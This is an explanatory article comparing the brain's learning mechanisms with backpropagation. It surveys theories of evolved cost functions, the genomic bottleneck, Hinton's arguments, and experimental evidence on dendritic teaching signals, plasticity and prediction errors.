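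They call this process bootstrapping. A duckling first memorizes what its parent looks like, then uses that memory to set goals that help it learn other things, such as how to forage. A brain area that recognizes faces might start with a crude innate test, such as two dots above a line. Once it can find faces, signals from areas that deal with social rewards could train it to distinguish expressions.

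The paper treats a good learning rule as necessary alongside cost functions. Its first hypothesis requires the brain to assign credit efficiently through many layers, and the paper argues that something close to backpropagation would be biologically feasible. It also holds that learning takes place in specialized structures, including some for short-term memory and others for choosing actions.

Marblestone has since emphasized cost functions more. In a December 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he said his "personal hunch" was that AI researchers had neglected them. He said engineers like mathematically simple cost functions, such as the error in predicting the next word, while evolution may have produced something more like a long program that sets a curriculum for each part of the brain. He thought it possible that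 the cortex uses "crappy versions of backprop". But he stressed that nobody knows, and he also took seriously the idea that the cortex has an unusually flexible way of predicting any part of its input from any other. In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he argues that AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, but that neuroscience can still reveal surprising things about training signals.

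The reward functions in this proposal would fit easily into a small genome, but the wiring they depend on would need more space. Patel suggested that each function might take only a line of code. A thousand lines of 80 characters would come to 80 kilobytes, about a ten-thousandth of the genome's 750 megabytes. But as Patel himself pointed out, a line such as "flinch if a spider approaches" needs something that can detect spiders. Marblestone agreed that a lot of the genome would have to go into wiring up these systems.

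### The learner and its teacher

Marblestone's recent statements draw heavily on Steven Byrnes. In *Two subsystems*, part of his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes uses "Learning Subsystem" for the parts of the brain that he thinks learn from scratch, such as the cortex. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reflexes and drives and sends the signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

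The Steering Subsystem has its own simple sensory systems. A region called the superior colliculus, for example, can detect faces and sudden movement without help from the visual cortex. But people also feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, and no innate circuit can recognize an admired scientist. The genome can't specify which neurons will come to represent one, since that depends on what each person learns.

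Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the Steering Subsystem from activity in the cortex. For example, one might predict flinching from two inputs, one for thoughts of spiders and one for thoughts of Tuesday. Both weights start at zero, and each error changes the weights of the active inputs by half the size of the error. If a person meets a spider on a Tuesday and flinches, both weights rise to 0.5. The next Tuesday passes without a spider or a flinch, so the Tuesday weight falls to 0.25. Flinching at a spider on a Friday then raises the spider weight to 0.75. If someone now says "there's a spider on your back", the Thought Assessor predicts a flinch with a strength of 0.75 from the thought alone, even though no innate detector has responded to a spider.

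This is ordinary error-driven learning, and a programmer could write it today. Byrnes adds a way for crude innate signals to become attached to abstract ideas. Songbirds show that brains can compute rewards of roughly this kind. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came out closer to or further from the memorized song, and these error signals largely stop when the bird sings to a mate. In an Asterisk essay, Marblestone cites this as support for Byrnes but acknowledges that the details of the theory are far from confirmed.

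People who accept the two subsystems can still disagree about which one sets human intelligence apart from deep learning. Byrnes thinks it is the cortex. But to one of his readers, who had built models of the basal ganglia, the cortex seemed to do roughly what a transformer does, and language models seemed to differ from people mainly in lacking anything like the older brain regions beneath it.

### Evidence from cell types

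If evolution put most of its detailed instructions into the Steering Subsystem, that part of the brain should have more cell types than the regions that learn. An innate circuit has to connect particular neurons without learning, and the easiest way to do that is to give those neurons distinctive surface molecules. A region that learns can reuse the same few cell types many times.

Recent atlases of the mouse brain, which classify neurons by the genes they use, fit this prediction. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reports that neuron types are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons than these regions, but its areas mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations. This was surprising because an earlier researcher had estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types.

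Chen and Macosko interpret the deep regions as a very elaborate reward function. That interpretation isn't independent evidence for Byrnes's view, since they thank him for inspiring it, and their preprint hasn't been peer reviewed. The atlases also can't show what all these cells are for. One of the paper's examples is swallowing, which requires precisely timed contractions of dozens of muscles and has to be coordinated with breathing. If most of the variety among these cells serves jobs like this, the brainstem could be very complicated and still send the cortex only a few simple teaching signals.

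Some cells do seem more involved in motivation. Stimulating specific groups of them in rodents can cause thirst, itch or nausea, and people have reported shame and despair when doctors stimulated their hypothalamus or midbrain. These results show that deep brain regions can produce such states, but not that the states guide how the cortex learns.

### The genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador attributes more of the brain's advantage to its wiring. He argues that animals have less to learn than machines because evolution has already built in much of what they need, and that they don't learn any better. A spider can spin a web soon after birth, and a monkey doesn't need to be bitten to fear snakes.

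The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one, so it must contain rules that generate them. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful, because wiring that has to be encoded so compactly can't depend on too many accidental details.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested the idea with artificial networks. A small network, representing the genome, generated the weights of a much larger network, representing the brain. Each unit in the large network had a label made of zeros and ones, like a set of molecules that a neuron either carries or lacks. The small network took the labels of two units as input and output the strength of the connection between them.

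The researchers first trained the large network on a task for a few steps. They trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as well as it could, then replaced the large network's weights with these imperfect copies and started again. Over many rounds, this favoured weights that both worked well and followed a compact rule. The measure of success was how well the large network performed with the generated weights, before any further training:

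| Task | Compression | Accuracy with generated weights | Accuracy after full training from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. Shuffling the generated weights for MNIST cut accuracy to that level, so the network's initial skill depended on which units were connected, not just on the overall mix of strong and weak connections. On the video game BeamRider, the network kept almost all of its skill at 492-fold compression and played very well at up to about 3,500-fold.

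Networks controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, were harder to compress. The main results used only 4.9-fold compression, but they provide the best evidence that a bottleneck can help. Ordinary networks often learned to move forward by tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs, while the compressed ones ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered much faster because they didn't have to unlearn a strange way of moving.

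On CIFAR-10, the generated weights started the network at a higher accuracy, but it then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy. This is the most important result for the question of why people learn quickly, and Shuvaev and colleagues say it surprised them. Compression sometimes helped with a new task. When they moved only the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network to reading house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data and the uncompressed version after 4.8. But moving the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, and an MNIST genome slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing.

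The experiment also used far less compression than a real genome would need, which for the human cortex is a factor of 100,000 to a million. The researchers used gradient descent for both learning and evolution, with each generation passing on what it had learned, which real genomes can't do. They call this biologically unrealistic but expect the overall effect to resemble that of natural selection.

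Byrnes has a different objection, that Zador's argument treats the whole brain alike. The examples of webs and snakes show that brains contain innate knowledge, but if that knowledge is in the brainstem, the cortex could still start out without any. Human babies are also an awkward case for Zador because they are nearly helpless. Shuvaev and colleagues use a simple model of survival in which animals with innate skills soon replace those that have to learn everything. The researchers concede that the model doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

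### Testing the evolutionary explanation

A complete wiring map of the hypothalamus and brainstem could count against the view that the difference lies in evolved cost functions, if it showed that only a handful of simple signals reach the cortex. Nobody can check this yet, because, as *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (Marblestone and Payne) points out, no one has a wiring diagram of the reward circuits in any mammal. Until someone does, defenders of this view can attribute almost any puzzling ability to an undiscovered innate drive.

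Engineers could also test the idea by giving a standard deep network a sequence of training signals like the ones Marblestone describes, along with the kind of experience a child has. If the network still needed far more data than a child, something else would probably explain the difference. The case for innate wiring would similarly weaken if better starting weights kept improving networks' initial performance without making them learn faster.

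People who place the difference in the cortex have a strong reply to this. Evolution can't have supplied a cost function for algebra, yet people can learn a new piece of algebra from a few examples. Curiosity or a wish to impress the teacher might keep a student working, but a reward signal doesn't explain how the student turns those examples into understanding. Elaborate steering circuits also aren't enough for mathematics, since mice and lizards have them too.

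Marblestone leans towards the view that the cortex had much of its potential before humans evolved, and that new social instincts put it to use. A creature that wants to watch and please its elders can learn to make a spear from them instead of inventing one. This could explain how people come to know so much, and it gives an answer about the mice. It explains less about how a person works alone on a problem nobody has taught them to solve, so evolved goals are more convincing as a partial explanation than as a complete one.

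### Hinton changes his mind

Hinton helped make backpropagation famous with a 1986 paper, and for decades afterwards he looked for ways a brain could do it. In 2007 he gave a talk titled "How to do backpropagation in a brain", and in 2020 he co-authored a proposal that the cortex represents errors as changes in activity.

By December 2022 Hinton had become much more doubtful. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, he wrote that backpropagation "remains implausible" as a model of how the cortex learns, despite considerable effort to make it work with real neurons. He proposed a rule without a backward pass. The network processes a real example and, separately, a fake one. Each layer adjusts its own weights to become more active for the real example and less active for the fake one, so no error travels between layers. He reported that this was somewhat slower than backpropagation and didn't generalize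 quite as well on several of the small problems he tried.

He also suggested why brains and computers might need different rules. Backpropagation requires an accurate record of the network's forward pass. Digital chips provide this by making every calculation exact, which uses a lot of energy. A brain runs on far less power, with neurons that all behave slightly differently, so it may have to use a rule that doesn't need such precision.

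Hinton had long assumed that making artificial networks more like the brain would make them better. In early 2023 he decided that this might be wrong. He explained to *MIT Technology Review* that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models have at most a trillion, yet GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, knew hundreds of times more than any one person. "So maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us," he said. On those figures, GPT-4 stored at least 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection. (OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, so the trillion is an estimate.)

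His other argument was that digital networks can share what they learn. Suppose two copies of the two-weight network, with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, each see one example. The first example has an input of 1 and a target of 2, which gives slopes of −2 and −0.5. The second has an input of 2 and a target of 4, which gives −8 and −2. If both copies use the average slopes, −5 and −1.25, with a step size of 0.1, they get the same new weights, 1.0 and 2.125, and each has learned from an example only the other saw. Thousands of copies of a large model can do this at once. People can't, because one person's synapses don't match up with another's. They have to describe what they know in words, which is much slower.

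### Different without being better

Lagerros infers from the brain's having a different algorithm that it has a secret sauce, which assumes that evolution found something better than backpropagation. Hinton gives a reason to think evolution had to settle for something that uses less energy. The brain could then have an unfamiliar algorithm that engineers would gain little by discovering, at least if they can afford a lot of electricity.

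Which learning rule is better also depends on what one measures. A person who lives to 65 has about two billion seconds in which to train 100 trillion connections, or roughly 50,000 connections per second. A language model has the opposite problem because it must fit an enormous amount of text into relatively few connections. Backpropagation could be better at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections, while the brain's rule learns more from each experience. In that case, someone who wanted to build a fast learner would still have a reason to study the brain.

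Hinton's comparison may underestimate the brain. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may hold more knowledge simply because it had more to learn from. Nobody has ever filled a human brain to capacity, so what a person knows sets only a lower limit on what 100 trillion connections can hold. The argument about sharing depends on digital hardware rather than on the learning algorithm. If someone programmed the cortex's algorithm into a computer, its copies could presumably share what they learned too.

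Byrnes would reply that the ability that needs explaining is making discoveries, not knowing a lot. He argued in 2025 that language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating human writing, whereas people developed language and science with nobody to imitate. This is the strongest answer to Hinton, because a better way of storing other people's discoveries might not help in making new ones. It becomes less convincing whenever a model discovers something that no person had. It also compares a single network with the work of billions of people over thousands of years.

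A fairer test would use backpropagation to train an artificial network with about as many connections as a brain, on about as much experience as a person has. If the network still learned much less than the person did, that would be strong evidence against Hinton's explanation, although the person's evolved goals and wiring might account for some of the gap. The evidence would be more direct if someone worked out the cortex's learning rule and found that it trained artificial networks better than backpropagation does, with the same architecture, starting weights and data.

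## Do cortical neurons receive individual error signals?

Neuroscientists can narrow down the cortex's learning rule by looking for the teaching signals it uses. If the brain approximates gradient descent efficiently, each neuron should receive a signal that reflects its own contribution to an error, whereas learning mainly by trial and error may need only one signal, broadcast to every neuron.

Suppose two neurons control a cursor. Neuron A moves it towards a target when it fires, and neuron B moves it away. If the cursor stops short, a vectorized signal would push A's activity up and B's down, while a scalar signal would be the same for both neurons. Dopamine works roughly like a scalar signal, because the brain releases it over large groups of neurons at once. In an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett says that learning from a scalar signal works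 but is inefficient, since "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal".

A scalar signal can also change A and B in opposite directions over many trials. Neurons' activity varies at random, and rewards will tend to follow moments when A happened to fire more and B less. Synapses that combine the reward with a record of their own neuron's recent activity can then gradually make A more active and B less. So if researchers observe only this change in activity, they can't tell which kind of signal caused it without recording the signal itself.

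Researchers also have to know which way each neuron should change. They could watch the brain of someone learning the piano and see which neurons changed, but nobody knows which neurons would be more active in a better pianist.

### Giving neurons a known job

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by assigning the neurons' roles themselves in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. The study, from Harnett's lab, appeared in *Nature* on 25 February 2026. In the 2025 preprint, six mice had their heads held still under a microscope while they faced a screen showing a striped pattern called a grating.

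The researchers picked eight or ten neurons in layer 5 of each mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain that helps with navigation and memory. They randomly assigned half to a group called P+ and half to a group called P−. A computer averaged the activity of each group and subtracted P− from P+. The higher the result, the further the grating turned from vertical towards horizontal, in steps of 15°. If it reached horizontal within 28 seconds, the mouse got a drop of sugar water.

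The researchers set the target so that the neurons' ordinary activity would have reached it on about half of the trials. From the ninth day, the mice's average success rate stayed above 75%. They improved mostly by making the P− neurons less active, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before. The two groups were mixed in a small patch of cortex, so the mice couldn't have learned the task by making the whole patch more or less active.

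Because neighbouring neurons were assigned to P+ or P− at random, a consistent difference between the signals they received would have to come from their roles in the task.

### The somato-dendritic residual

Many theories of learning in the cortex put the teaching signal in the apical dendrites, so Francioni and colleagues compared each neuron's dendrites with its cell body, or soma. They used a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell, which happens when a neuron fires. They measured the glow at two points on the trunk of the apical dendrite, one close to the soma, as a stand-in for it, and the other just below the apical tuft.

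Most bursts of activity appeared at both points at about the same time, but their relative sizes varied a lot. For each neuron, the researchers drew the straight line that best predicted the size of the dendritic event from the size of the somatic one. The somato-dendritic residual is how far above or below that line the actual dendritic event falls. Suppose a neuron's dendritic events are usually 0.8 times as large as its somatic ones. A somatic event of size 10 should then come with a dendritic event of size 8. If the dendritic event is 9.5 instead, the residual is +1.5 and the dendrite has amplified the event, whereas if it is 6, the residual is −2 and the dendrite has attenuated it.

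To test whether the residual was just measurement noise, Francioni and colleagues tried to use the activity of surrounding neurons in the previous two seconds to predict whether an event would be amplified or attenuated. This worked for about 20% of 466 neurons, and for those the predictions were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anaesthesia also lowered the residual. Earlier studies had found that anaesthesia weakens feedback from other brain areas, so this drop would be expected if the residual reflects such feedback.

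The residuals contained some information about how well the mouse was doing. In the preprint, a simple classifier used them to distinguish rewarded trials from unrewarded ones with 63% accuracy, based on the two seconds after the mouse reached the target or ran out of time. Based on the two seconds before that moment, it predicted the outcome with 57% accuracy.

These accuracies are above chance but low, and they don't show that the dendrites received an error signal, because the classifier might have been detecting the dendrites' responses to what the mouse saw. After a success the mouse saw a horizontal grating for two seconds, and after a failure it saw a black screen. The grating would also tend to be closer to horizontal just before a success.

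### Opposite signals in neighbouring neurons

What the mouse saw can't so easily explain the main result. The researchers divided each session into periods when the error was falling and periods when it was rising, and compared the dendrites of the two groups. This is how a dendrite's response to an event should differ from its usual size under a scalar signal that rises when things improve, and how it did differ:

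| Dendrites | Error | Scalar signal | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P+ | Falling | Larger | Larger |
| P+ | Rising | Smaller | Smaller |
| P− | Falling | Larger | Smaller |
| P− | Rising | Smaller | Larger |

The pattern appeared in all six mice. Both groups of neurons were in the same animal, which saw the same grating and expected the same reward, but their dendrites responded in opposite ways. The direction of the signals also predicted how the neurons' activity changed as the mice learned.

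Francioni and colleagues then tried to block the signals in a second set of mice. Layer 1, the outermost layer of the cortex, contains inhibitory cells that act on apical dendrites. The researchers used light to switch on one type of these cells throughout the task. The opposite signals disappeared, the classifiers could no longer decode reward or outcome from the residuals, and learning was disrupted. The researchers had reset the target to suit the neurons' activity under the light, so the disruption wasn't simply due to a harder target.

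The light also made the layer 5 neurons less active overall, and apical dendrites probably do more than receive teaching signals. If they also help a mouse connect the grating with the reward, for example, blocking them could prevent learning by disrupting that connection. The experiment shows that the mice needed normal activity in their dendrites or in the inhibitory cells to learn, but not that they needed the error signals.

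### Teaching signals or something else

Backpropagation sends each neuron a signal proportional to the current error, but the signals in the mice followed how fast the error was rising or falling. If the grating is still 60° from the target but turning towards it, backpropagation would send a large correction, whereas the dendrites responded to the decrease in error.

This result could also arise without a teaching signal. The error falls exactly when P+ activity rises relative to P− activity. If dendrites simply respond more strongly when their own neuron is becoming more active, P+ dendrites would be amplified while the error fell and P− dendrites while it rose. Francioni and colleagues partly addressed this by looking only at neurons whose somas were equally active when the error fell and when it rose, and P+ and P− dendrites still showed opposite signals.

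But two bursts of equal size can contain spikes in different patterns. When a neuron fires, the spike also travels back into its dendrites. *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo* (Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues, 2026) recorded voltage directly, which is much faster than recording calcium, and found that spikes travelled further into the distant dendrites when the neuron's firing was accelerating, and less far during long, fast runs of spikes. Francioni and colleagues took 15 images a second, which is too slow to tell these patterns apart. A P+ neuron whose firing accelerates as the grating turns the right way might therefore show a large dendritic response that comes from its own spikes.

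Wong-Campos and colleagues also found that voltage rose and fell largely together throughout a neuron's apical dendrites, with only weak signs that separate branches behaved independently. This doesn't refute the study of learning in mice, because they recorded neurons in layer 2/3, which are smaller than those in layer 5, and their mice were anaesthetized or resting quietly. But it does mean that a difference in activity between dendrite and soma isn't necessarily a signal from elsewhere in the brain.

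Neurons outside P+ and P− make the result harder to interpret. Those whose activity tended to rise and fall with one of the two groups had dendritic signals like that group's, even though they had no direct effect on the grating. They might have affected it indirectly through their connections to P+ or P− neurons, in which case backpropagation would send them teaching signals too. Or a neuron's dendritic signals might depend on which neurons it is usually active with, whether or not it contributes to the error.

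Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the signals may serve moment-to-moment computation instead of changing synapses. They also don't know where the signals come from. Higher areas of the cortex could send them, as in the models that approximate backpropagation, but they could also come from dopamine or similar chemicals, or from nearby neurons. It is also unclear whether each area computes its own errors or receives them from the next area along. They think their results might fit difference target propagation as well as they fit backpropagation.

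Another reason not to treat the result as a discovery of backpropagation is that the task averaged the neurons in each group, so every neuron in a group had equal influence. The study could therefore show the sign of a teaching signal but not whether its size matched a neuron's contribution. Some methods work fairly well with only the correct sign, as sign symmetry shows in artificial networks. The result is still the best evidence so far that the cortex has something better than a single broadcast signal, and it removes one old reason for thinking that the brain couldn't approximate gradient descent.

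### Looking for gradients in human brains

Recordings from people have been less encouraging for backpropagation. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in two existing datasets. In one, eight people had each viewed 10,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner, which shows where brain activity changes but is slow. In the other, four different people had viewed 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce. MEG is fast but locates activity less precisely.

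The researchers showed the same images to DINOv3, a vision network that learns without labels. For each image, they recorded the activations at each layer on the forward pass, then calculated the loss and recorded the gradients at each layer as backpropagation sent the error back. They fitted linear models to predict each person's brain activity from the activations or the gradients, and tested the predictions on held-out images.

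If the brain runs something like backpropagation, an artificial network's gradients should predict some of the brain's activity. They should predict later activity than the network's activations do, because the error isn't available until the forward pass has finished. Gradients from the last layers should match the brain first and those from the early layers last, the reverse of the order for activations. Gradients from early layers should also match activity in early visual areas, because they would change the synapses there.

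The gradients from DINOv3 and seven other vision networks predicted brain activity. They improved slightly on predictions from the activations alone, mainly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after an image appeared. But while the activations matched brain activity in the expected order in both time and space, the gradients did not. Gradients from all the layers matched the MEG recordings best at the same moment, when the last layer's activations also matched best. In the fMRI data, gradients from the network's late layers best fitted early visual areas, and gradients from its early layers best fitted higher areas.

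The spatial pattern was only weakly reversed. The correlation between a brain area's distance from the primary visual cortex and its best-matching gradient layer was −0.27, compared with 0.35 for the activations. It's fairer to say that the expected order was missing than that the brain reverses it.

### What the human recordings exclude

These results are evidence against the most literal form of backpropagation in the brain, in which the cortex first processes an image and then sends errors back, one area at a time, as a strong and separate wave of activity. They are less informative about other ways the brain might approximate gradient descent.

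Nobody knows what loss a person's visual cortex is reducing, if it is reducing one. DINOv3 learns by training one network to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. The gradient depends heavily on the choice of loss. When the two-weight network from earlier outputs 1, the slope for w1 is −2 if the target is 2 and +2 if the target is 0, even though the network and its input are the same. A brain could therefore be doing perfect backpropagation on some other loss and still have error signals quite unlike DINOv3's.

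The people were also mostly just looking at pictures, though those in the fMRI scanner had to say whether they had seen each one before. An adult's visual cortex may have little left to correct when they look at an ordinary photograph, so any teaching signals might have been faint. Recordings from people learning to see something difficult, such as tumours in X-rays, would be a better test.

The measurements are coarse, too. Each point in an fMRI scan combines the activity of a great many neurons. If Francioni and colleagues are right that neighbouring neurons can receive opposite signals, those signals would largely cancel out in the scan. Raugel and colleagues reduced the MEG data to one sample about every 33 milliseconds, so they couldn't have seen the order of a backward sweep that took less time than that. Even the activations predicted the MEG data with a correlation of at most about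 0.08.

Some models, including predictive coding and those based on bursts, don't predict a separate, later wave of errors in the first place.

The finding that gradients predict brain activity at all is similarly weak evidence for backpropagation. A network's gradients for an image depend partly on its activations for that image, so the gradients contain information about what the image shows. A linear model may be able to use some of that information more easily from the gradients than from the activations. The brain activity that the gradients predict could therefore reflect ordinary perception rather than learning.

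Raugel and colleagues accept that gradient-based learning remains possible, but suggest that the brain may update its synapses in a different and potentially more efficient way. Their data don't measure efficiency, so the suggestion that the brain's method is more efficient needs separate evidence, as does Lagerros's argument for a secret sauce.

### How synapses change

Teaching signals only matter if they change synapses, and some synapses in the brain change in ways that look very little like a small step down a gradient. The clearest example comes from place cells in the hippocampus. Each of these neurons fires when the animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field.

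A place cell can acquire its place field after a single pass through a location, by behavioural timescale plasticity. A plateau potential, which is a long burst of electrical activity in the cell's distant dendrites, triggers the change. According to the review *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, a single plateau can strengthen synapses that were active within a few seconds before or after it, even if they didn't make the cell fire. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, by contrast, the two connected neurons have to fire within tens of milliseconds of each other, usually many times.

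Suppose a plateau occurs in one of a mouse's neurons as the mouse runs past a water spout on a track. The neuron's inputs that were active two seconds earlier, as the mouse approached the spout, become stronger. On the next lap the neuron starts to fire before the mouse reaches the spout, so it has learned something like a prediction from one experience.

This looks like a good candidate for part of the brain's advantage over deep learning. The plateau is also a signal to an individual neuron, since it can occur in one cell and not its neighbour. But it isn't clear that the plateau represents an error. Plateaus are more likely when inhibition is weak, input is strong and the chemical conditions are right, as when an animal explores somewhere new. The plateau may work more as an instruction to store the current situation than as a measure of the neuron's error.

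The hippocampus learns this way, but the rest of the brain may not. A system that stores individual events needs to change quickly, whereas the visual cortex might lose what it had already learned if it changed as drastically after each glance. A version of this rule did work in Galloni and colleagues' simulated cortex, but its dendrites received an error signal.

### Different rules in one neuron

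A single neuron may use more than one learning rule. In 2025, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported in *Science* that synapses on different parts of the same neurons followed different rules while mice learned a movement. They studied layer 2/3 of the motor cortex. On the basal dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired. On the apical dendrites, strengthening depended on whether nearby synapses were active at the same time, and the neuron's own firing seemed to matter much less.

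An earlier experiment in the auditory cortex also found a difference between compartments. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (2022), Godenzini, Shai and Palmer taught mice to fear a sound. Afterwards the sound produced larger responses in the apical tufts of layer 2/3 neurons, but not in their basal dendrites, and made the neurons fire more.

Standard deep learning uses one rule for all of a unit's connections, but two rules in one neuron could together approximate gradient descent. In the dendritic models of backpropagation, synapses on the basal dendrites learn from an error that synapses on the apical dendrites deliver, so one would expect the two kinds to follow different rules. However, a rule that strengthens groups of synapses whenever they are active together doesn't need an error, and might simply help a neuron respond to common combinations of inputs.

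Some recent work fits the second interpretation. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) describes a study in *Science* by Noguchi and colleagues, who recorded from place cells in the CA3 region of the hippocampus while mice explored a virtual world. When the whole environment changed, the most distant dendrites responded to the new places first, and the soma followed. When only the rewards moved, the dendrites near the soma adapted faster, while the distant ones kept information about the old locations longer.

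Eilif Muller, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, thinks this shows that learning in the dendrites begins without supervision. His group's unpublished simulations of rat cortex behave similarly. Synapses near the soma strengthened only after dozens of precisely timed pairings with spikes, while distant ones could strengthen without any spike if enough of them were active together.

Another neuroscientist, Gabrielle Girardeau, cautioned Mesa that what looks like a dendrite acting independently may come from activity elsewhere in the network, because neurons in CA3 have so many connections with each other. A neuron could also first learn the statistics of its input without supervision, then use errors to adapt what it has learned to a task, as many artificial networks do.

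### Responses to broken predictions

If the cortex represents prediction errors, as predictive coding proposes, some neurons should fire when the world doesn't match what an animal expects. Experimenters can test this without knowing a neuron's role in a task.

In 2012, Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener put mice on a treadmill in a virtual corridor that moved past as they ran. When the scene suddenly stopped while a mouse was still running, some neurons in its visual cortex responded strongly. These mismatch responses look like prediction errors, because running should make the scene move. Rebecca Jordan and Keller later found that other neurons responded in the opposite direction to the same event, as one would expect if the cortex used one set of cells to signal more movement than predicted and another to signal less. Having two sets would let the cortex signal both kinds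 of error even though neurons can't fire a negative number of spikes.

Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem challenged this interpretation in 2021. They showed mice gratings that moved independently of the animals' running, and found strong responses when the gratings stopped. The neurons that responded were more likely than others to be tuned to slow movement, and running made the responses larger. A neuron like that can respond to a stationary scene without predicting anything, because it is tuned to slow movement. It responds more during running because running makes many visual neurons more active.

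Keller's group replied in 2023 by showing that a sudden stop in the scene's movement produced a much larger response when that movement had been linked to the mouse's running than when it hadn't. The difference depended on the mouse's experience of the link. This is hard to explain by a preference for slow movement alone, so at least part of the response seems to reflect what the mouse had learned to expect.

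A broader challenge comes from experiments that separate surprise from change. Suppose an animal learns that three identical images are always followed by a different one. A fourth identical image is then unexpected, while the usual different image is an expected change. In 2024, Jacob Westerberg and colleagues reported tests of this kind in mice and monkeys. The expected change produced strong responses throughout the visual cortex, but the unexpected repeat produced responses mainly in higher areas. If every level of the cortex constantly calculated prediction errors, early areas should have responded to the unexpected repeat as well. It is possible that early areas predict only simple things, such as how a scene moves when the animal runs, and leave longer patterns to higher areas.

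Even if a neuron does signal a prediction error, the signal might not drive learning. An animal may need to look at something unexpected or run away from it, and a neuron that helps with this could respond to errors without changing any synapses. Predictive coding uses the same errors for perception and learning, but the mismatch experiments mostly test perception.

### Memory inside cells

All the positions so far assume that learning mainly changes the connections between neurons, but a small minority of researchers disagree. The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that animals remember quantities such as distances and durations, and that a brain would do better to store these numbers in molecules inside its cells, from which it could retrieve them for calculations.

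In 2014, Fredrik Johansson and colleagues trained individual neurons in the cerebellum of ferrets by stimulating their inputs directly. The neurons learned to pause at the right time after the start of a signal. The stimulation bypassed much of the circuit thought to keep time, so the timing seemed to happen inside the cell. In 2018, David Glanzman's group gave sea slugs repeated electric shocks, which made them more sensitive to touch. When the group injected RNA from these slugs into untrained ones, the untrained slugs became more sensitive too.

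Neither experiment shows that cells store facts or skills in this way. The RNA could have changed how excitable the slugs' neurons were without carrying any specific memory. If the view were right, counting synapses would underestimate how much a brain can store, and a rule for changing synapses would describe only part of learning. The view wouldn't rule out gradient descent, though, because a network can follow the gradient of any quantity that affects its output, including one inside a cell.

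### Changing the neurons' jobs

Brain-computer interfaces offer a more direct way to tell learning rules apart, because experimenters can change what a neuron does and watch how the brain responds. The two-weight network shows why this should work. Let w1 be a connection in the brain and w2 be the interface, which the experimenter controls. The network starts with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, and the target is 2. The experimenter then changes w2 to −2, so the output drops from 1 to −1.

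A learner that sends errors back through a copy of w2 must update that copy when w2 changes. Until it does, it will multiply the error of −3 by the old value, 2, and get −6, when the correct signal is +6. With a step size of 0.1, w1 rises to 1.1 and the output falls to −2.2, further from the target. A learner that uses trial and error learns slowly but doesn't have this problem. If it raises w1 slightly, the loss goes up, so it lowers w1 instead.

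In 2022, Jacob Portes, Christian Schmid and James Murray proposed a test based on this idea. A brain that sends neurons individual errors needs an internal model of how its activity affects the outcome, and that model will never be perfect. Its learning should therefore deviate from the true gradient in a consistent direction, while learning from a scalar reward should follow the gradient on average. In simulations of people or animals moving a cursor, they could distinguish the two kinds of learning using only the kind of data a laboratory could collect.

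Experimenters already change the mapping in this way. Zhao, Stealey and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct roles of neuronal phenotypes during neurofeedback adaptation*, trained two macaques to move a cursor with neurons in their motor cortex, then rotated the cursor's movements by 50° or 90°. The monkeys' paths curved at first and straightened with practice. If their brains had still been using the old mapping to assign credit, the corrections should have been partly right after a 50° rotation, since the cosine of 50° is about 0.64, and no help after a 90° rotation, since the cosine of 90° is zero. An outdated mapping wouldn't impair learning from a scalar reward in either case.

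Zhao and colleagues weren't testing learning rules, and their experiment can't settle the question. Both monkeys did all the 50° sessions before the 90° ones, so practice could hide a difference between the two. A monkey can also compensate by aiming to one side of the target, which might not require new learning in the neurons that control the cursor.

Using fewer neurons makes this kind of strategy easier to detect. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, a single neuron in a mouse's motor cortex controlled how close a water spout came to its mouth. The researchers chose a new neuron for each session and recorded hundreds of others at the same time. With a vectorized signal, the chosen neuron and those that drive it should change most. A scalar signal would also change many neurons that were active before the reward but did not contribute to it.

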